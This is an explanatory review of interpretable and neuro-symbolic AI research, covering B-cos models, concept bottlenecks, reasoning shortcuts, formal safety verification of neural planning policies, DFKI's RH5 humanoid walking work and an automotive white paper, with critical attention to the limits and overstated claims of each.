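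Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) then applied the B-cos method to language models in *B-cos LM*. They worked at Saarland University, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the Research Training Group. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in sorting news and detecting hate speech, and by 4.21 points in judging film reviews. The explanations were better at identifying the words that mattered. Removing the words that an explanation ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 14.63 points more than with the best competing method on an ordinary model. Five human raters also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand.

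But the conversion made one bias worse. In the hate-speech data, 49 per cent of the test texts containing the word "black" had a positive label. The ordinary model gave that label to 53 per cent of them, the standard B-cos model to 57 per cent and a version with B = 2.5 to 74 per cent. Faithful explanations make such a bias easier to find, but someone still has to look for and correct it. The experiments covered only text classifiers, not the generative models behind chatbots.

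### Concept bottlenecks

A map of important pixels does not identify what the network detected there. A concept bottleneck model converts an image into scores for named concepts, such as "beak" or "wing", and a simple classifier then uses only those scores. Lee cites a 2024 model of this type as an example of fusion. Such models can still mislead. Earlier ones, for example, often linked a concept to the wrong part of the image.

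*CFM* (2026), by Wittenmayer, Rao and three colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, addressed this by dividing each image into small patches. A small network describes each patch with a few of 8,192 learned concepts, and a program names each concept by finding the closest match in a large vocabulary. On ImageNet, the system reached 78.9 per cent accuracy, against 80.2 per cent for a simple classifier that used the original, uninterpretable features. On a set of photographs of places, it scored slightly higher than the classifier, at 55.4 against 55.1 per cent.

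Human raters judged more than half of about 1,000 concepts to be mostly or completely consistent, but many were less clear. The researchers also say the naming needs improvement. Jonas Fischer, who heads the research group, said in idw's *When AI reveals what it sees* (2026) that people need to understand the basis of a decision to check whether it is "correct for the right reasons".

### Reasoning shortcuts

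Logical rules do not settle that question, because a model can obey them while using the wrong concepts. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car with this rule:

- If there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop.

The developers train the network on camera images labelled only "stop" or "go", and nobody marks the pedestrians. The network could then learn to report a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian. The car would still stop every time, so neither training nor ordinary testing would reveal the mistake. Now suppose that the developers reuse the network with a second rule:

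- In an emergency, drive on if there is no pedestrian.

The network classifies the pedestrian as a red light, and the car drives on. The explanation for an earlier stop would also be wrong, because the log would show a red light that was never there.

Marconato, Vergari and Teso (2023) had already concluded in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that such shortcuts cast doubt on the trustworthiness and interpretability of existing neurosymbolic models. The shortcuts arise from the rules, the training data, the training objective and the range of functions the network can learn.

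Better training data can sometimes rule out shortcuts. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits only from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. More traffic images would not help the car, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind and works out when a set of rules allows only the intended concepts. Developers could use this analysis to find ambiguities before training.

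*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy the rule "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian will never break the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake".

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, but this takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to label every possible combination. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a method that needs less labelling because it compares new inputs with a few labelled examples. With one example per concept, a standard score for recognising the concepts rose from 4 to 96 per cent on a task with handwritten digits. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because real traffic scenes vary far more than digits. Another option is to train several models and compare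 the concepts they learn, since differences suggest a shortcut. Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open problem to design effective remedies that need little labelling.

DFKI's planning policies avoid the problem because their input is already symbolic. A robot would have to derive those symbols from its sensor data, and the problem could recur in that step.

### From benchmark scores to reliability in use

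A benchmark estimates how often a system succeeds on problems from a particular source. In their planning experiments, Müller and colleagues generated test problems of each size until the estimated success rate was accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 90 per cent probability. They counted a policy as scaling to a given size if it solved at least 30 per cent of the problems of that size. This threshold is sensible for comparing policies, but a policy that fails on 70 per cent of orders would be unusable in a warehouse.

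Results also depend on where the test problems come from. In Rovers, the best Q-value policy reached the limit of 100 objects on generated problems, but it solved only 37.8 per cent of the competition's harder problems within a minute. Another limitation is that none of these experiments compared a neuro-explicit model with a current large general-purpose model.

Rare failures are the hardest to rule out by testing. If a system passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A machine that makes thousands of decisions a day could then fail several times daily. To rule this out, engineers need either far more tests or a proof that covers every case.

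## Formal proofs and trials on robots and in driving

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced policy predicate abstraction, a way to prove that a neural policy never reaches an unsafe state. All three authors work at Saarland University, and Jörg Hoffmann is the only one who also works at DFKI. The policy is an ordinary neural network. The explicit part is a planning model of the surroundings, which is needed for the proof but has no role in controlling the system afterwards.

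### How policy predicate abstraction works

Checking every state separately soon becomes impossible, since twenty variables with ten possible values each give 100 billion billion states. The method therefore groups states by conditions that are either true or false, such as "the position is at least 5". It records a step from one group to another if the policy would lead from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no chain of steps leads from the start to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe, because any real route to danger would also appear as a chain of groups. However, the method can raise false alarms, because a chain of groups can exist where no real route does.

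Suppose that a cart moves between positions 0 and 10. It starts at 0 and must never reach 10. The policy moves it right by 1 from every position up to 6, and left by 1 from position 7 onwards. The condition "at least 5" gives two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 10. The cart can step from 4 to 5, and the second group contains the unsafe position, so the method raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because the cart turns back at 7. Adding the condition "at least 8" splits the second group:

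| Group | What the policy does | Groups the cart can enter next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Moves right | 0 to 4, 5 to 7 |
| 5 to 7 | Moves right from 5 and 6, left from 7 | 5 to 7 |
| 8 to 10 | Moves left | 5 to 7, 8 to 10 |

The group 5 to 7 never leads to 8, so the cart cannot reach 10. This proof works only because it takes the policy into account. Ordinary predicate abstraction considers every possible action, including a move to the right from 7, so it would again report that the cart might reach 10.

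Nobody can read off what the policy does in each group when it is a real network, so the researchers turn the question into a formula and pass it to a solver, a program that either finds a state satisfying the formula or proves that none exists. For the cart, the formula would describe a position from 5 to 7 at which the network chooses "right" and the next position is at least 8. The formula has to include the whole network. Each neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so every additional neuron can double the number of cases.

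Vinzent and colleagues reduced this work with Marabou, a solver for neural networks that allows fractions where the planning model has only whole numbers. If no solution exists even when fractions are allowed, none exists in whole numbers either. If Marabou returns a fraction, such as position 6.5, the program searches again, once among positions up to 6 and once from 7 upwards.

### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

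The first experiments used small planning problems, such as restacking six or eight blocks without putting too many on the table. The networks had two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In Blocksworld, the method proved the policies safe from every permitted start. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it did so for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states. In Racetrack, a driving game on a grid, it proved nothing until the conditions put every state in its own group, so grouping no longer saved any work. A simple program that listed all reachable states checked Racetrack in less than a second but ran out of memory on all the other problems.

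People had chosen the conditions for these experiments by hand. Too few conditions produced large groups and difficult problems for the solver, while too many produced an enormous number of groups. In 2023, *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, automated this step. After an alarm, their program first checks whether the suspicious series of actions could lead to an unsafe state, and then whether the policy would choose those actions. If the policy departs from the series in some state, the program finds another state in the same group where the policy does choose the required action, and adds a condition that separates the two.

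In the cart example, the policy turns back at 7 but still moves right at 6, so the new condition could be "at least 7". Together with the condition "at position 10", this also proves safety, since the cart only moves left from 7, 8 and 9. The researchers proved that the procedure always ends with a correct verdict, but they gave no useful limit on its running time.

The program could use up to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per policy. Of 27 policies, it proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 unresolved. The table shows the results for policies that ignored the cost of moves, and for Transport, where a truck must not cross a bridge while overloaded.

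| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | Safe, 9 seconds | Safe, 13 seconds | Safe, 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | Safe, 4 minutes | Safe, 5 minutes | Safe, 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | Safe, 8.1 hours | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Sliding tiles | Unsafe, 5 minutes | Safe, 11.1 hours | Safe, 11.7 hours |
| Transport | Unsafe, 1 second | Unsafe, 64 seconds | Unsafe, 1 second |

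Policies that took the cost of moves into account were harder to check, and 5 of those 12 remained unresolved. Adding two blocks could increase the checking time from minutes to hours, even with very small networks.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, an established program for checking whether a system meets a specification. None of nuXmv's methods proved any policy safe within the time limit. On the six unsafe policies, nuXmv was faster than their own method on three and much slower on the other three, the Transport policies. nuXmv was not designed for neural networks, so these results are good evidence that the task needs specialised tools, but they do not show how the method compares with other such tools.

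A proof of safety also does not show that the blocks ever end up in the right order. A policy stops if it selects an action that is impossible in the current state, and it then counts as safe because it can do no further harm.

### Bounds on the probability of failure

In the early version, a proof had to hold even if a move that could go wrong did so at the worst possible moment, however unlikely that was. This is too strict for many machines, because a gripper that drops one block in a million may be acceptable. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) therefore extended the method to calculate how likely a policy is to reach an unsafe state from the worst permitted start.

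The groups give an upper bound on the probability of failure, because they include every real route to danger and perhaps some false ones. Routes that the program has confirmed give a lower bound. The program then refines the groups until the bounds are at most 5 percentage points apart. For a policy with 16 neurons per layer and four blocks, it took 18 seconds to place the probability between 37 and 41 per cent. For the network with 64 neurons per layer, it took about two hours to place it between 17 and 19 per cent.

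Under the same time and memory limits, the program finished 16 of 32 such analyses. Of the rest, five narrowed the probability of failure to a range of less than 30 percentage points, but ten showed only that it lay between 10 and 100 per cent. Five established model checkers for probabilistic systems, again not designed for neural networks, together solved only one of the 32 cases.

The researchers had changed the test problems so that unsafe states could occur by chance, for example by making blocks fall onto the table. In ten of the 16 completed analyses, the probability of failure was 95 per cent or more, and the lowest upper bound in the whole experiment was 19 per cent. The method can measure how dangerous a small policy is, but no policy in these experiments was certified to have a failure rate that a factory or hospital would accept.

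### The gap between the model and the world

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 method as having limited applicability because it needs both the network's internals and a formal model of the decision problem. A company that buys a controller could not use the method if it lacked either the controller's weights or an exact description of what each action does.

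The proofs also cover only plain networks that pass numbers from layer to layer, whereas DFKI's learned planning policies use graph neural networks. The policies that generalised to problems with 100 objects therefore have no safety proofs. In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues described support for graph neural networks as a major step still to come. Their 2026 paper also leaves continuous variables to future work, so the method cannot yet directly handle the position and speed of a real car.

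A proof holds only as far as the model matches the world. Suppose the cart's sensor gives readings that are 3 too low. At position 9, the policy receives a reading of 6 and moves right, and the cart reaches 10. The proof is still correct, but it covers only a cart with a perfect sensor. Engineers could include the error in the model. The same policy is still safe if readings can be wrong by up to 2, because the lowest possible reading at position 9 is then 7. But engineers would have to measure how large the error can become, which a solver cannot do. Anyone certifying such a system, for example under the AI Act, would need to examine the model as carefully as the proof.

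This problem is common across the field. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated surroundings, while real systems face disturbances and change over time. They distinguish step-wise methods, which check single decisions, from multi-step methods, which check what a series of decisions leads to. A step-wise method can prove that a robot never chooses "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead, but cannot rule out a series of individually harmless moves that ends in a collision. Policy predicate abstraction can check for such a series, which is more useful. Like other multi-step methods, its main weakness is that the work grows very quickly with the size of the problem. Marzari and colleagues add that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which makes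 it hard to compare the Saarbrücken method with its specialised alternatives.

When a verifier finds a policy unsafe, developers still have to work out how to repair it. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) use the verifier's findings to train the policy further. Their policies are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. When the verifier finds a violation, the program goes back a number of steps and trains from there, so that the policy can learn to avoid the danger in time.

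König and colleagues in Clausthal and Rostock tested this on two standard control problems with continuous variables. In CartPole, where a policy has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still far from the target of 200. In the other, a car must gain momentum to get out of a valley. There, 53 of 60 runs produced a policy that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps.

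They also found that policies with nearly perfect scores in ordinary CartPole tests could not be verified for all 200 steps. For one of them, the proof reached only step 27. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because this verifier also overestimates which states the system can reach.

### VeryHuman and the walking robot

DFKI has tried to combine learning and proof on a humanoid robot. Its Robotics Innovation Center and Rolf Drechsler's Cyber-Physical Systems department, both in Bremen, worked on the project VeryHuman from June 2020 to May 2024 with funding from the German research ministry. They started from the difficulty of defining walking. DFKI's *VeryHuman* discusses requiring the head to be above the shoulders and the shoulders above the waist, but a robot standing still also meets this requirement. Without a better description, developers can neither write a good reward for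 reinforcement learning nor state what they want to prove.

In *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023), Harnack, Lüth and colleagues proposed deriving the reward from a symbolic description of the intended behaviour. They modelled this behaviour as a hybrid automaton, which consists of distinct stages with continuous movement inside each one. In one stage, for example, the robot could stand on its left leg while the right leg swings forward, and the next stage would begin when the right foot touches the ground. The automaton reduces the number of states the learning program has to consider, which makes learning more efficient. As with other methods that add knowledge only through training, the finished policy would still need a separate proof.

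In DFKI's *Synergizing sub-symbolic and symbolic AI* (2024), the institute announced a "pioneering approach to safe and verifiable humanoid walking" and reported that its robot RH5 had walked at 0.43 metres per second. A reader could easily assume that the robot had learned to walk and that somebody had verified the result. But the same announcement attributes the walking to two established techniques, zero-moment-point planning and whole-body control. Bergonzani, Popescu and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Dynamic Walking with RH5 Humanoid Robot*, describe how the controller works:

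1. An operator sets the speed and direction with a joystick, and a program plans the next two footsteps.
2. The program plans a path for the zero-moment point, the point on the ground where the contact force has no tendency to tip the robot over. This point has to stay within the area that the feet support.
3. A simplified model, which treats the robot as a pendulum of constant height, gives the matching movement of the robot's centre of mass.
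4. The whole-body controller calculates how every joint should accelerate, 1,000 times a second, within the limits of the motors and the friction on the ground.

The third step uses this equation:

z = c − (h/g) a

Here z is the position of the zero-moment point, c the position of the centre of mass, h its height, a its acceleration and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the centre of mass is 1 metre above the ground and accelerates forwards at 1 metre per second squared, the zero-moment point is about 10 centimetres behind it. Greater acceleration moves the point further back, until it leaves the foot and the robot tips.

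All four steps are explicit and none uses a learned policy, so the walk provides little evidence about neuro-explicit AI, though it was respectable engineering. RH5 is about 2 metres tall when complete, but it walked without its head and arms, in a straight line of about 2 metres. Its feet often touched the ground too early, and the controller absorbed the impacts to some extent. Bergonzani and colleagues attribute the early contacts to differences between the real robot and the model. Such differences could also invalidate a safety proof, unless the model allowed for them.

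VeryHuman produced a learned controller, but for hopping rather than walking. Its researchers also published a mathematical analysis of the starting states from which a pendulum controller succeeds, but that controller was conventional. No title on DFKI's publication list for the project mentions a proof about a learned policy, and neither the announcement nor the walking paper reports a learned policy walking on RH5. These results therefore don't include the project's goal, a walking policy that is both learned and verified.

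DFKI also overstated how new the speed was. Its announcement said that this was, to the researchers' knowledge, the first time a humanoid robot had walked dynamically at up to 0.43 metres per second. The paper claims only that it was a first for RH5, and lists two faster robots of similar size: DRC-Hubo+ at 0.44 metres per second and Lola, which has active toe joints, at 0.92.

### The driving cases in the Accenture white paper

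In October 2024, DFKI and the consultancy Accenture presented the white paper *Responsible AI in the Automotive Industry*. It argues that deep learning is not trustworthy enough for highly critical uses such as autonomous driving, and proposes neuro-explicit AI as the solution, supported by two main use cases.

The first case combines deep reinforcement learning with online planning, in which a program works out the next actions while the car is driving. Such a planner can compare possible futures, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb or stepping into the road. According to the paper, the combination can improve safety and performance in uncertain situations. The second case adds knowledge about the physical properties of objects, such as how they reflect light, to make object recognition more accurate and less sensitive to disturbances.

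Both ideas are plausible, but DFKI's announcement gives no collision rates, names no simulator or underlying study, and mentions no trial on a real road. "Can improve safety" could mean a large reduction in accidents across thousands of varied scenes or a small one in a few simulated crossings.

Accenture also has a commercial interest in the white paper's message, because the paper recommends that companies set up AI governance structures across their departments and Accenture sells advice on such matters. DFKI is promoting its own approach. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are good reasons to ask for figures that outsiders can check.

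A convincing test would run the combined system, the network alone and the planner alone through the same traffic scenes and count each one's collisions. The simulated pedestrians would also have to behave differently from those in the planner's model. If the simulator and the planner use the same assumptions about when people cross the road, the planner will predict the pedestrians unusually well, and the results will look better than they would on a real street.
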